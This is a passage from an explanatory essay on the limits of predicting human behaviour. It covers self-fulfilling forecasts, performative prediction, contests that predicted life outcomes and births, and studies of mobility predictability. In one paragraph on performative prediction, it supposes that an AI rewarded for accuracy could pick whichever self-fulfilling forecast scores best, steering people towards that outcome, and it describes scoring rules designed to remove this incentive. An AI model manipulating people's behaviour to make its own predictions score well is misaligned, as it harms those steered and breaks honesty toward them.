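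The correct forecast in the example is an aggregate prediction. It allows for a net loss of 200 votes without identifying any voter who changed sides.

The proof also does not give the location of the fixed point. To find it, the polling firm would need to know the whole reaction function, including how far voters will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, concludes that forecasters may never find the correct number even if it exists. Evidence from real elections is of limited help because researchers disagree about how strongly polls push voters towards the leading or the trailing party, according to Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) shows that when a policymaker will react to a forecast in a way the forecaster can't fully anticipate,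 the forecast that minimises expected squared error is generally biased.

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to an economy with uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

### When no published number is right

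Scriven objected to Simon that voters may react to who is ahead rather than to the exact margin. Suppose A would get 53% without a forecast, but some supporters want A to do well without winning. If a forecast puts A above 50%, they switch to B and A gets 48%. Otherwise A gets 53%. Any published forecast of A's share would therefore be wrong, and so would any forecast of the winner. If the switching reduced A's share by only two points, a forecast of 51% would be correct.

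A jump in the other direction can make two conflicting forecasts correct. Suppose A gets 55% of the vote if the forecast puts A ahead and 45% if it puts A behind. A forecast of either 55% or 45% would then be correct, and the polling firm would decide the election by choosing which to publish. Some evidence suggests that voters respond to rankings. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study by Pons and Tricaud of 22,557 French parliamentary and local elections, in which public rankings influenced strategic decisions and also created a bandwagon effect in favour of the leader.

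Palacio-Vera's model has a similar case. He distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do what they expect others to do. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. When nearly everyone is a tracker, a public forecast can be correct even if no correct private forecast is possible, because people who believe the public forecast make it true. The forecaster's main problem is then getting people to believe the forecast.

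One person's reaction to a prediction can be all-or-nothing. Suppose Maria resents her manager's forecasts, so she stays if he tells her that she will probably resign and resigns if he tells her anything else. No forecast he gives her can then be right, whether it is a definite claim or a probability. But if her reaction is gradual, a correct probability exists. For example, if her chance of resigning falls steadily from 90% when he announces a 0% chance to 10% when he announces a 100% chance, an announcement of 50% is correct, though it gives him little help with planning.

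A forecaster can also deal with jumps by randomising. In the election that A can win only if the firm forecasts that A won't, the firm could toss a coin to decide whether to publish 50%, which gives A 53%, or 51%, which gives A 48%. Over many such elections, the forecasts and the results would both average 50.5%, although every single forecast would be wrong. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a forecaster can always learn a randomised rule that is calibrated both overall and within many subgroups, meaning that its forecasts match the outcomes on average in each. This holds however abruptly outcomes respond, and the forecaster learns the rule by making forecasts and observing what happens.

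Perdomo also shows that calibrated forecasts can be uninformative. In his example, an event happens one percentage point more often than announced if the announced chance is 50% or less, and one point less often if it is higher. A forecaster who mixes 50% with a number just above it is calibrated, but the event then happens about half the time, and the forecasts explain none of the variation and have the largest squared error possible in this example. No forecaster is more accurate than one who always announces 0%, who is wrong only 1% of the time because the announcement changes what people do and makes the event rare.

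### Models that change their own data

In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues brought these questions into machine learning under the name *performative prediction*. The earlier economists studied one central forecast about a whole economy, whereas a machine-learning model makes a separate prediction for each person, and each prediction may change what that person does. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a bank's credit model, which can lead customers to change their finances to get a better score, until the model no longer works.

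In the standard framework, θ stands for the settings of a model, and D(θ) for the data that people produce once someone puts that model into use. Risk(θ, D) is the model's average error on data D. A model θ* is *performatively stable* if

Risk(θ*, D(θ*)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ*)) for every available θ

Once a stable model is in use, no other available model would fit the resulting data better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never give a reason to replace it. Another model might still have a lower error on the data its own use would produce. A model is *performatively optimal* if its error on its own data, Risk(θ, D(θ)), is no higher than any other available model's error on the data that model would produce.

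Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining their models. In the first election, this would mean publishing 60%, observing 57.5%, publishing that next time, and so on. Each round leaves an error a quarter as large as the last, and the forecasts soon settle at 58%. If A lost one and a half points, instead of a quarter, for each point the forecast was above 50%, a correct forecast of 54% would still exist, but retraining would move the forecast away from it, from 60% to 45% and then to 67.5%. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that retraining converges on a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model, given certain conditions on how the error is measured.

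Hardt and Mendler-Dünner argue that a model can predict well either because it has learned what people already tend to do or because its owner uses it to steer them towards more predictable behaviour. A video platform that expects a visitor to like a clip will display it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. The platform's record of correct predictions about individual visitors then overstates how well it would have predicted their viewing if it had not promoted any clips to them.

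Good results on existing users can also mislead a company about new ones. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) analyse a worst case in which the people in the training sample fulfil the model's predictions while the wider population does the opposite. They prove limits on how much the model's performance can differ between the sample and the population, and illustrate these limits with data on assigning people to job training.

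When either of two forecasts would come true if made, as with 45% and 55% in the bandwagon election, an AI rewarded for accuracy might choose the one that scores better. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proposes training procedures that avoid this by treating the outcome as fixed while adjusting the prediction. The AI ends up with an honest forecast and gets no reward for steering people towards one outcome over another, which removes its motive to manipulate them. The forecast still influences people, and which outcome occurs depends on accidents such as the AI's starting point.

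### Discoveries nobody can forecast

Karl Popper's argument against predicting history would apply even if nobody ever reacted to a forecast. In Mises Wire's summary, the growth of human knowledge influences the course of history, and nobody can predict by rational methods how knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the future course of history. The argument depends mostly on the premise that the growth of knowledge is unpredictable, which is plausible because anyone who could describe next century's discoveries in full would already have made them.

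But Popper's conclusion applies to less social behaviour than it may seem to, because his argument is weaker over short periods and when the outcome depends less on new ideas. A demographer in 1950 could forecast the next year's births without foreseeing any invention, but an accurate forecast for 1975 would have had to account for the contraceptive pill, which did not yet exist. Quetelet's yearly marriage totals and Maria's decision this spring are more like the one-year forecast.

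The second premise also has gaps. A forecaster may be able to predict that someone will probably solve a problem within ten years without knowing the solution. And an AI that had already made a discovery could predict some of what people would do once they made it too, though it might still be unable to foresee its own later discoveries or what people would do with them. In a separate argument published in 1950, which Takács discusses, Popper used Kurt Gödel's work in logic to conclude that no predictor can predict itself. If he was right, an AI would have particular trouble predicting people whose choices depend heavily on the AI's own choices.

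### Keeping the forecast secret

Asimov's psychohistorians hid their forecasts so that people could not react to them. Secrecy would keep the polling firm's forecast of 60% correct, but only if the firm also avoided acting on it. Perdomo notes that school counsellors often give extra attention to pupils whose predicted probability of graduating falls below a threshold. A pupil who never learns of the forecast may then graduate because of the help it prompted, which would make the forecast look wrong.

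Keeping a prediction secret works against Scriven's avoider only if he lacks the information or computing power to reproduce the prediction himself. Secrecy doesn't help predict someone who decides by tossing a coin, and it doesn't answer Popper's argument.

The philosopher Catherine Greene argues in Daily Philosophy that forecasters can avoid people's reactions by keeping predictions secret, and that more computing power might even let them predict those reactions. She thinks a deeper obstacle is that social generalisations hold only if other things stay equal, and researchers often don't know which things. For example, most political scientists agree that democracies do not fight one another but disagree about why, so they cannot list the conditions under which this would stop being true.

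The third difficulty, which Greene considers the hardest to overcome, lies in the concepts people use to describe society. Chemists can define gold by its atomic structure, but "poverty" groups together features such as hunger and low income, none of which is required, and its meaning changes with the society. Few people in 1920 would have counted lack of access to technology as a form of poverty, but someone without the internet today may struggle to use a bank or deal with the government. This makes it hard to tell whether a forecast that poverty will end has come true. Greene advises predicting things that are easy to measure, such as population numbers.

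Her argument is persuasive about revolutions and the fall of empires, but it gives more reason to doubt that some questions have clear answers than to doubt that people are predictable. The firm's records can settle whether Maria resigned by 31 December, but two managers who watched her all year could disagree about whether she had become disloyal.

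## Predicting the course of a life from surveys and public records

Whether a couple had a baby or a landlord evicted a family is as easy to check as whether Maria resigned. Researchers have used outcomes like these in contests where many teams predict the same things about the same people. The organisers already know the outcomes and hide some of them from the teams, so the predictions can't change what anyone does. If every team does badly, the cause is unlikely to be one researcher's mistake or one poor method.

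### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known contest to predict how individual lives turn out. The contest used data from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers collected the data at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15 by interviewing parents, teachers and eventually the children, testing the children, and visiting their homes. Contestants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the first nine years, and six outcomes from age 15 for half the families. They had to predict the same six outcomes for the other half.

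Valid predictions came from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning. *The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) gives the best R² for each outcome. The last column of the table below converts each R² into the reduction in typical (root-mean-square) error compared with predicting the average for everyone.

| Outcome at age 15 | Best R² | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|
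| Household's material hardship | 0.23 | 12% |
| Child's grade average | 0.19 | 10% |
| Child's grit (perseverance) | 0.06 | 3% |
| Eviction | 0.05 | 2.5% |
| Caregiver's job training | 0.05 | 2.5% |
| Caregiver's layoff | 0.03 | 1.5% |

Real forecasting would have been harder still, because the teams could learn from other families' outcomes at age 15, which nobody would have had when the children were 9.

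The organisers also built a simple model with four variables. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured when the child was 9. The best submissions could use thousands of variables but predicted only slightly better than this model, and many other submissions did worse than it.

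The teams used a wide range of methods but made similar predictions. For every outcome, even the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth. Combining the submissions therefore helped little. All the teams did well on most families and badly on the same few, usually those in which the child had very high or very low grades or the family had gone through an eviction or a layoff.

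A score this low can still be useful for directing help. Suppose 60 of 1,000 families will face eviction, and a model picks out 100 families, of whom 20 will face it. The R² is only about 0.04. But an agency that can help 100 families would reach 20 of the 60 by following the model, and about 6 by choosing at random. The agency still would not know which 20 of its 100 families would face eviction.

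The same data can support accurate statements about groups. In *What failure to predict life outcomes can teach us*, the sociologist Filiz Garip points out that researchers who cannot forecast each child's grades can still describe racial differences in school performance or estimate how education affects earnings.

### Bella, Lola and Hennessey

Lundberg and colleagues distinguish an algorithm's learning error from the spread of outcomes among people with identical records. To find out where that spread comes from, they interviewed 40 families from the study, choosing many whose child had much higher or lower grades than the best model predicted. The lead interviewer in each conversation did not know the child's predicted or actual grades.

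Charles's term in the basement was one of several events that happened after the last survey the model used. Another child, Bella, had a settled early childhood with two working parents. Then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. The model predicted a grade average of 3.06, but she reported 1.50.

Lola did better than predicted, with 3.75 instead of 3.04. Her mother was involved in illegal activities for a time, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning, and her grandparents rebuilt their basement so that she and her mother could move in. All this could have been recorded, but the survey did not measure Lola's network of helpers.

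For Hennessey, the survey did include a relevant question, but the answer options were too coarse. At 9 she said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. In the interview she described physical fights and a mother who sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police. Her survey answer gave the model no way to distinguish her from other children who chose the same option. It predicted 2.71, and she reported 1.25.

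These accounts show how predictions can fail, but not how much of the total error each kind of failure causes. The researchers picked surprising cases, and people who know how their lives turned out can usually find a reason for it. Some children who lose a father keep up their grades, so even a model that included the death could have been wrong about Bella.

Recording more about each family would not necessarily solve the problem. Fewer people would have identical records but different outcomes, but the algorithm would have more quantities to estimate from the same number of families. Even if an expert cut the 12,942 variables to 1,000 and allowed them to interact only in pairs, a model would have to estimate 500,500 quantities from 2,121 families. The interviews also did not identify a short list of missing questions that would have made much difference overall.

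Lundberg and colleagues expect predictability to be low except when an outcome closely follows its own past value or the prediction is for a very short time ahead, such as a day.

### Hundreds of outcomes

The six outcomes in the Challenge might have been unusually hard to predict. In October 2026, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues tested this in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* by predicting 484 outcomes at age 15 from the same study's first nine years of data. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. With so many models, one can score best by luck, so they chose the best model on one set of families and tested it on another.

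The median R² across the outcomes was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average for everyone. The most predictable outcome, with an R² of 0.63, was whether the child's main caregiver was married to the other biological parent. The R² for household income was 0.53. The other eight of the top ten outcomes were measures of the child's height, weight or skin colour.

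Most of these are lasting conditions. A heavy nine-year-old is likely to be a heavy fifteen-year-old, and predicting this doesn't require knowing what the child will decide. The results therefore fit the exception that Lundberg and colleagues made for outcomes that can be predicted from their earlier values.

The complex models also predicted little better than simple ones. Cantrell and colleagues compared each winning model with a regression on the single most informative variable, and the median gain in R² was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, it was 0.06. The gain was larger for height, where the child's sex alone gave an R² of 0.33 and the winning model reached 0.62. But the simple model also reached 0.62 when the researchers added one more variable, the child's height relative to other children at age 9.

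Outcomes about parents (median 0.11) were easier to predict than outcomes about their teenagers (median 0.02). Composite scores, such as the average of answers to 11 questions about hunger, unpaid bills and other hardships, had a median of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes. Averaging removes some of the noise in single answers, as it does across voters in an election. Whether a girl gets good grades in general should therefore be easier to predict than whether she gets an A in mathematics.

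How far these results extend depends partly on the methods. Cantrell and colleagues used standard software, trained each model on at most about 1,700 families and let it use no more than 50 variables. They did not test newer models already trained on other data. Still, on the five outcomes that both studies covered, their automated procedure did about as well as the Challenge winners, who had worked on each outcome by hand. The six-year horizon also matters, because social services often need predictions for the next few weeks or months.

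### Who will have a child

Dutch researchers could test whether a much larger dataset would help, because the Netherlands keeps linked records of its residents' jobs, incomes, homes, marriages and relatives. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which teams used data up to 2020 to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child between 2021 and 2023. In one part, 147 researchers in 41 teams used a detailed survey and trained their models on the known outcomes of 987 people. In the other, 12 teams used the public registers and trained on about four million people.

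The organisers scored the predictions with a measure called *F1*, which combines two proportions. *Precision* is the share of people predicted to have a child who did have one. *Recall* is the share of people who had a child whom the model had correctly picked out. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect forecaster has an F1 score of 1. Someone who predicts that nobody will have a child is right for 85% of the people in the registers, but has a recall of 0 and so an F1 of 0.

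The best model built on the registers scored 0.59. Out of every 1,000 people, about 150 had a child. The model predicted that about 175 would, and 96 of them did, but it missed the other 54 people who had a child. The best survey model scored 0.76. Of the people it predicted would have a child, 91% did, but it also missed about a third of those who had one.

Much of the models' accuracy came from asking people whether they thought they would have more children and how soon they hoped to have the next one. A model that used only these two answers scored 0.64, and 62% of the submitted models did no better. When the organisers removed all information about intentions from the winning survey model, its score fell from 0.76 to 0.65. People could also answer the question about timing by saying that they or their partner were already pregnant, so a few of the births in early 2021 hardly needed predicting.

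The gap between 0.76 and 0.59 exaggerates the survey's advantage, because births were more common among the survey respondents, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. After Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, the survey model scored 0.63, with a margin of error that included 0.59. But when they tested both models on the same people, the register model's squared error was about a third larger. Survey answers from fewer than 2,000 people, many of whom had said whether they wanted children, were at least as useful as records of four million people that lacked this information.

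Sivak and colleagues also report that the best models' F1 scores were three times that of a simple model using facts such as age, partnership and existing children. That comparison overstates the best models' advantage. The simple model predicted a child only when the estimated chance was above 50%, and it scored 0.19 on the registers, less than the 0.26 from predicting a child for everybody. The winning register team had chosen its cut-off to maximise F1. R² does not depend on a cut-off, and it rose on the registers from 0.15 for the simple model to 0.35 for the best one. In the survey it rose from 0.38 for intentions alone to 0.53. These results are still clearly better than the American contest's, though they cover a shorter horizon and a different kind of outcome.

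Newer methods did not help. The winner in both parts of the contest added up the results of many decision trees, each of which splits people into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions. One team trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on about 19 million sequences of life events, and this model scored 0.57 on the registers.

Another team turned each person's records into a short written biography and trained a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict from the text whether that person would have a child. The model also scored 0.57, but the biographies included a prediction from a decision-tree model, and the team attributed the score mainly to that prediction. The language model did worse without it. This is weak evidence about the best language models of late 2026, because Llama 3.1 8B was small even in 2024 and limits on computing power kept each biography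 to about three pages.

Training on more people would not have helped much either, since the best register model barely improved beyond about 100,000 people. The top five register models all missed the same 21% of parents.

### A ceiling set by biology

Researchers rarely know how much of the remaining error is due to chance. For births they can estimate it, because medical studies have measured how long couples take to conceive and how often pregnancies fail. Sivak and colleagues used these figures to simulate a population in which they knew everything that affected births except chance.

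They started with 1,231 women from the survey who had given their age, partnership status and intentions. They drew repeatedly from this group to build two artificial populations, one the size of the survey and one of 500,000 people to represent the registers.

Next they simulated three years of each woman's life. If she had a partner and wanted a child within three years, she tried to conceive every month. Her chance of conceiving each month depended on her age and on two values the researchers assigned at random: her level of fertility and the age at which she would become sterile. If she conceived, another random draw determined whether the pregnancy ended in a birth. Two women of the same age who both had partners and wanted a child could therefore have different outcomes, because one conceived in the first month and the other conceived too late to give birth within the three years.

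In the simulation, women without a partner had no children. Women who had a partner but did not want a child had one only if their contraception failed, and the researchers assigned these births at random. They tried several figures for how common such births are, from 1% of all births to 17%, the estimated share of Dutch births that are unplanned.

Finally, they fitted a simple model to part of the artificial population, using only age, partnership and intentions, and tested it on the rest. Only these three factors and chance affected births, so any mistakes the model made were due to chance.

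When contraceptive failure caused 1% of births, the model scored 0.94 on the survey-sized population and 0.96 on the larger one. When it caused 17%, the model scored 0.86 and 0.88. Recall is lower in the second case because the model cannot predict births from contraceptive failure, so it can find at most 83% of all births. Precision was about 91% in both cases because some women who try for a child do not have one in time.

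The best real score, 0.76, is well below this range, so bad luck in conception and pregnancy explains only part of the shortfall. Sivak and colleagues think the true ceiling is probably lower than their estimate, because the simulated women never change their minds, separate from their partners or put off trying. But genetic or medical data might reveal some of the differences in fertility that the simulation treats as random, which would raise the ceiling.

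The maximum score of 0.88 also assumes a forecaster who knows what every woman wants. The registers do not record this, so the best possible score from the registers alone is probably lower, though nobody knows by how much.

### life2vec and LifeSentence

Two other projects have made stronger claims for treating a life as a sequence of events, like the words in a sentence. For the first, life2vec, Germans Savcisens and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on the records of six million Danes. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) credits life2vec with showing that the order and timing of events carry information about mortality and other outcomes.

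This is an easy test for mortality, because age alone predicts much about who will die in the next few years. A model needs to beat predictions based on age and a few other basic facts. The Dutch contest was a harder test of the method. The transformer that scored 0.57 there used an approach similar to life2vec's and lost narrowly to decision trees with about 100 hand-picked variables. The contest was about births rather than deaths, so it does not refute the Danish results, but it gives no reason to think that the method makes lives much more predictable in general.

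Liu and colleagues started with a 24-billion-parameter language model that had already learned from ordinary text how schooling, jobs and illnesses are related. They trained it further on the life histories of about 52,000 people in a long-running German survey and tested the resulting model, LifeSentence, on about 13,000 others. In the main test, LifeSentence received a person's history up to a random point and predicted which of 20 types of event, such as marriage, a job change or a diagnosis, would be recorded next and at what age it happened.

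LifeSentence predicted the right type of event 61.6% of the time. XGBoost, a decision-tree method, was right 58.2% of the time, and logistic regression 52.9%. The gap was wider for predicting both the event and the age at which it happened, which LifeSentence got right in 35.3% of cases and XGBoost in 15.0%. That is about 2.4 times as many, although the paper's abstract calls it a threefold improvement.

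These figures are hard to compare with the results of the contests, because the next recorded event is often easy to guess. In the German data, the next event after the start of military service is almost always its end. The researchers also added a retirement at age 67 for anyone without an earlier pension record, and a model could learn that rule. Predicting what comes next is also different from predicting whether a particular event will happen by a particular date. When Liu and colleagues used LifeSentence to predict when a given type of event would next occur in someone's life, it was wrong by 4.2 years on average.

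LifeSentence also produces one future for each person, without a calibrated probability. It might predict that Maria will change jobs at 34, but her manager would not know whether the chance is 90% or 30%. Liu and colleagues say that the model needs calibrated probabilities before anyone applies it to individuals.

### Whether the limit will last

In *The AI Calculation Debate*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) treats such failures as evidence of a deep limit on AI. He compares AI forecasters to twentieth-century central planners, who, according to the economist Friedrich Hayek, could never gather the knowledge they needed. Sunstein attributes the difficulty to inadequate data rather than randomness, because too many factors affect some outcomes and people influence one another in ways that multiply those factors. According to the publisher's description of Sunstein's *Imperfect Oracle*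 (2025), AI cannot always predict accurately, "not today, not tomorrow, and not the day after, either." Harvard Law School reports that his examples include revolutions, hit songs and whether two people will fall in love.

Sunstein uses the Fragile Families Challenge as one of his main illustrations. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, he says the models did only slightly better than chance at predicting outcomes for the following year. This makes the result sound worse than it was. The predictions covered a gap of six years, and the best models did slightly better than the four-variable benchmark, rather than chance. For hardship and grades, they did clearly better than a forecaster who knew nothing about the families.

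Sunstein also concedes that a powerful AI with rich enough data might give an accurate range of probabilities for an outcome, and that these ranges may narrow as AI improves, though not for every problem. His argument is therefore mainly against definite claims about what will happen, and is compatible with good predictions about individuals.

If the obstacle is missing data, whether it lasts depends on whether people can collect that data. The American survey could have recorded some of what it missed, such as Lola's neighbour, but not Bella's father's death, which happened after the last survey. Neither a better survey of nine-year-olds nor a more intelligent reader of the old one would have solved that problem. For births, part of the obstacle does look like randomness, at least in practice, because removing it would require facts about individual cells and monthly cycles that nobody is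 likely to have.

The contests are therefore good evidence about predicting several years ahead from surveys and official records, but much weaker evidence about forecasting from other sources. The American data covered each childhood at only a few points, years apart, and the Dutch registers contained what people had to report to the state. Neither included people's messages, conversations or what had happened to them the week before. The contests also had no equivalent of test-retest consistency, which would have shown how much of a teenager's self-reported grade average was misreporting.

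The contestants also couldn't ask the people in the data any questions. An AI that talked to Hennessey when she was 9 could have asked what she meant by "not very close". If it had talked to Bella again when she was 14, it could have learned that her father had died, though its forecast would then have covered one year instead of six.

In a single round of the Dutch survey in 2020, people were asked whether they hoped to have a child within three years. About a third of those who hoped to did not have one, and about 40% of the respondents who had a child in that time had not said they hoped for one that soon. A forecaster who asked repeatedly might learn when someone's plans changed, but no contest has yet tested this.

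## Predicting daily movements and what becomes popular

In the American and Dutch contests, forecasters had to predict years ahead using records with little detail about ordinary days. A mobile phone can log its owner's location many times a day. This gives forecasters a long history of one person's behaviour, and they only have to predict the next few hours.

### Where the 93% comes from

*Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2010) used three months of mobile-phone billing records. Each record identified the tower nearest to the caller, which located the caller to within about 3 square kilometres. From about 10 million customers, the researchers chose 50,000 who used their phones often and visited more than two places. They asked how accurately the best possible method could predict each person's location in the next hour from their past locations.

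They first measured each person's *entropy*, the average uncertainty about their next location, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and S bits is the uncertainty of a choice among 2^S equally likely places. Based only on the number of places a typical person visited, the entropy was about 6 bits, equivalent to 64 equally likely places. Including the order of the visits and the time spent at each place reduced it to 0.8 bits, equivalent to fewer than two places.

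The lower figure depends on how much the record repeats itself. For every hour in the record, a computer finds the shortest run of locations, starting at that hour, that has not occurred earlier. People with regular lives repeat long stretches, so their new runs are long. If the record covers n hours and the average length of these runs is Λ, the estimate is

S ≈ log₂(n) / Λ

Three months is about 2,200 hours, so an average run of 14 hours gives an entropy of 11.1/14, or 0.8 bits. The real records had many gaps, because a typical customer made no call in about 70% of the hours. Song and colleagues estimated what the entropy would have been without gaps and dropped the 5,000 people with the most missing hours.

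Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, converts entropy into a limit on accuracy. Suppose a person moves among N places and the best guess about the next one is right with probability Π. The uncertainty is greatest if, whenever the guess is wrong, the other N − 1 places are all equally likely. Therefore

S ≤ −Π log₂(Π) − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

The first two terms are the uncertainty about whether the guess is right, and the last is the uncertainty about where the person is if it is wrong. A higher Π makes the right-hand side smaller, so Π is highest when the two sides are equal. For 0.8 bits and 64 places, that is about 93%. Most people's limits were close to this figure, and nobody's was below 80%. People who regularly covered hundreds of kilometres were as predictable as those who stayed within about ten.

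### A student with five places

Suppose a student, Tom, divides his time equally among five places. Each hour he has an 80% chance of staying where he is and a 5% chance of moving to each of the other four. A forecaster who knows only that he uses the five places equally has log₂(5), or 2.32, bits of uncertainty about where he will be and can be right 20% of the time. If the forecaster also knows where Tom is now, the uncertainty falls to 1.12 bits, and Fano's inequality limits the forecaster's accuracy to 80%.

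The forecaster can reach this limit by predicting every hour that Tom will stay put. These predictions are right 80% of the time but miss every move. When Tom moves, nobody can guess his destination correctly more than 25% of the time.

Now suppose Tom always visits the five places in the same order, still with a 20% chance of moving on each hour, so only the timing of his moves is uncertain. His entropy falls to 0.72 bits and the formula's limit rises to 89%, but a forecaster still can't be right about the next hour more than 80% of the time. The limit is too high because it is based on the other four places being equally likely when the forecaster wrongly guesses that Tom will stay put, but only the next place in his order is possible.

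So real methods may be unable to reach the 93% ceiling. Song and colleagues made no forecasts of their own, but they found that people were at their most usual place for that hour of the week about 70% of the time, rising to 90% at night and dropping around lunch and the journey home. The estimated ceiling can also be too low, because the repetition method usually overestimates entropy when records are short, according to *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018). And someone who could read Tom's calendar might beat a ceiling based only on his past locations.

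*Human behavior is 93 percent predictable, research shows* (2010), from Northeastern University's press office, claimed much more than the paper did. Turchin cites phone studies as part of his case that individuals are surprisingly predictable.

### Staying put and moving on

Two papers tested how much of the predictability came from people not moving: *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (Ikanovic and Mollgaard, 2016) and *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (Cuttone, Lehmann and González, 2016). Both used data from phones that Danish university students carried for a long-running study. They compared predicting where a student would be after a fixed time with predicting the next place the student would go after leaving the current one.

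| Task | Upper limit | Accuracy of a simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Location in an hour, to within 1.7 km (Ikanovic and Mollgaard) | 95.5% | 88.3% (always "stays put") |
| Location in 15 minutes, to within 50 m (Cuttone and colleagues) | about 95% | about 70% (always "stays put") |
| Next place (Ikanovic and Mollgaard) | 71.1% | 39.8% (the usual next stop from here) |
| Next place (Cuttone and colleagues) | about 68% | about 40% (the usual next stop from here) |

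At almost the same scale as the original study, a rule that always predicts a person will stay put came within about seven points of the supposed limit. The rule's accuracy also depends on the scale. With 400-metre squares, it was right about 91% of the time for 15-minute steps and 70% for four-hour steps. Researchers could push the figure as close to 100% as they liked by using shorter steps or larger squares.

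The next place is harder to predict partly because people keep going somewhere new. Between a fifth and a quarter of the students' moves were to places they had not visited before in the study. Over a year, a student visited about 200 places and went to roughly 70% of them only once. The rate of discovery stayed at about four new places a week. A method that chooses only among places already in the record cannot predict these first visits.

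Cuttone and colleagues also tried to predict only whether a person's next stop would be a new place. Their best model identified 65% of the new places, but its predictions of a new place were right only 30% of the time, compared with 20–25% for random guesses. The people studied were students, who change classrooms and may explore more than older people, so an office worker's next stop may be easier to predict.

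### Routine days and unusual ones

A person's own history is very useful for predicting their movements on routine days but nearly useless on unusual ones. *Mixing Individual and Collective Behaviours to Predict Out-of-Routine Mobility* (Bontorin, Centellegher and colleagues, 2024) compared two simple models on phone data from New York, Boston and Seattle. One model used only where that person had previously gone from their current location, and the other used only where everyone had gone from there. Each model made five guesses, each a rectangle of about 1.2 by 0.6 kilometres.

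When a day's movements closely matched an earlier day's, the person's own history included the right destination about 97% of the time. When the two days overlapped by less than a fifth, the person's history included it only 7–10% of the time, while the crowd's history included it 40–47% of the time. The crowd model makes reference-class predictions, since everyone leaving the same location gets the same five guesses. It did best near busy centres, where many people go to the same few places.

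The researchers could sort days into routine and unusual only after seeing what happened, but a forecaster has to make predictions beforehand. They therefore built a third model that gives the crowd's movements more weight when a person's past moves from a location were more varied. Across all trips, it was 12–15% more accurate than a model using only the person's own history.

The 2020 pandemic disrupted many routines at once. Models trained on earlier data predicted movements from March to August. By August, the individual model had lost about 44% of its March accuracy, while the crowd model had lost less than 5%.

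This also means a model can score highly when its test is full of routine trips. *Trajectory Test-Train Overlap in Next-Location Prediction Datasets* (2022) found that, across five standard datasets, 43–72% of test journeys shared at least half their points with training journeys.

### Language models and the next stop

Language models have not removed these difficulties. *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (Wang, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 1,000 residents of Shenzhen, China. The model received each person's movements up to 2 p.m. on a Monday and ranked 100 places by how likely the person was to go there next. A random ranking would put the right place first 1% of the time.

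The model was right 5.6% of the time with no information from earlier days and 18.5% of the time with six days of history. A simple rule that picked the person's most visited place, breaking ties by recency, was right 33.0% of the time. The rule used only information in the model's prompt, so the model had missed regularities in the data it was given.

Giving the model the person's age, gender, occupation and income made no detectable difference to its accuracy. Giving it another person's details lowered its accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, so the model was using this information.

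About 45% of the destinations were not in the person's earlier record, and the model predicted only 0.4% of these correctly, no better than chance. But not all of these places were new to the person. The record began on a Tuesday, so even a regular Monday appointment would have looked like a first visit. The test also excluded people who made no qualifying move that afternoon, so it did not measure how well the model could predict that someone would stay put.

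The comparison with the simple rule depends on how the researchers chose the 99 wrong answers. In the main test, these were the places nearest to the person, so the right answer was often the farthest on the list. Always choosing the farthest place was right 61.6% of the time, better than any of the predictive models. When the wrong answers were popular places across the city, GPT-5.5 scored 64.3% on a sample of 300 people and the frequency rule scored 43.8%. But choosing the nearest place, with no knowledge of the person, scored 65.2% on the full set of 1,979 people. Neither version of the test shows how well a language model could predict someone's next stop from all the places in a city.

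Models built specifically for movement data are improving. The model described in *TraXion* (2026) included the correct next place in its top ten guesses 5 to 9 percentage points more often than the strongest earlier methods in tests on Tokyo, Stockholm and Austin. Two other models were better at predicting when the visit would happen but much worse at predicting where.

### Eight charts for the same songs

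People may choose where to buy lunch largely by habit, but they often choose music by what others are playing. Suppose two equally good songs start with one download each, and each new listener downloads one of them, with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. After thousands of listeners, the first song's share is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If the listeners ignored one another and chose at random, its share would end up close to 50%, for the same reason that the independent voters' total was easy to predict.

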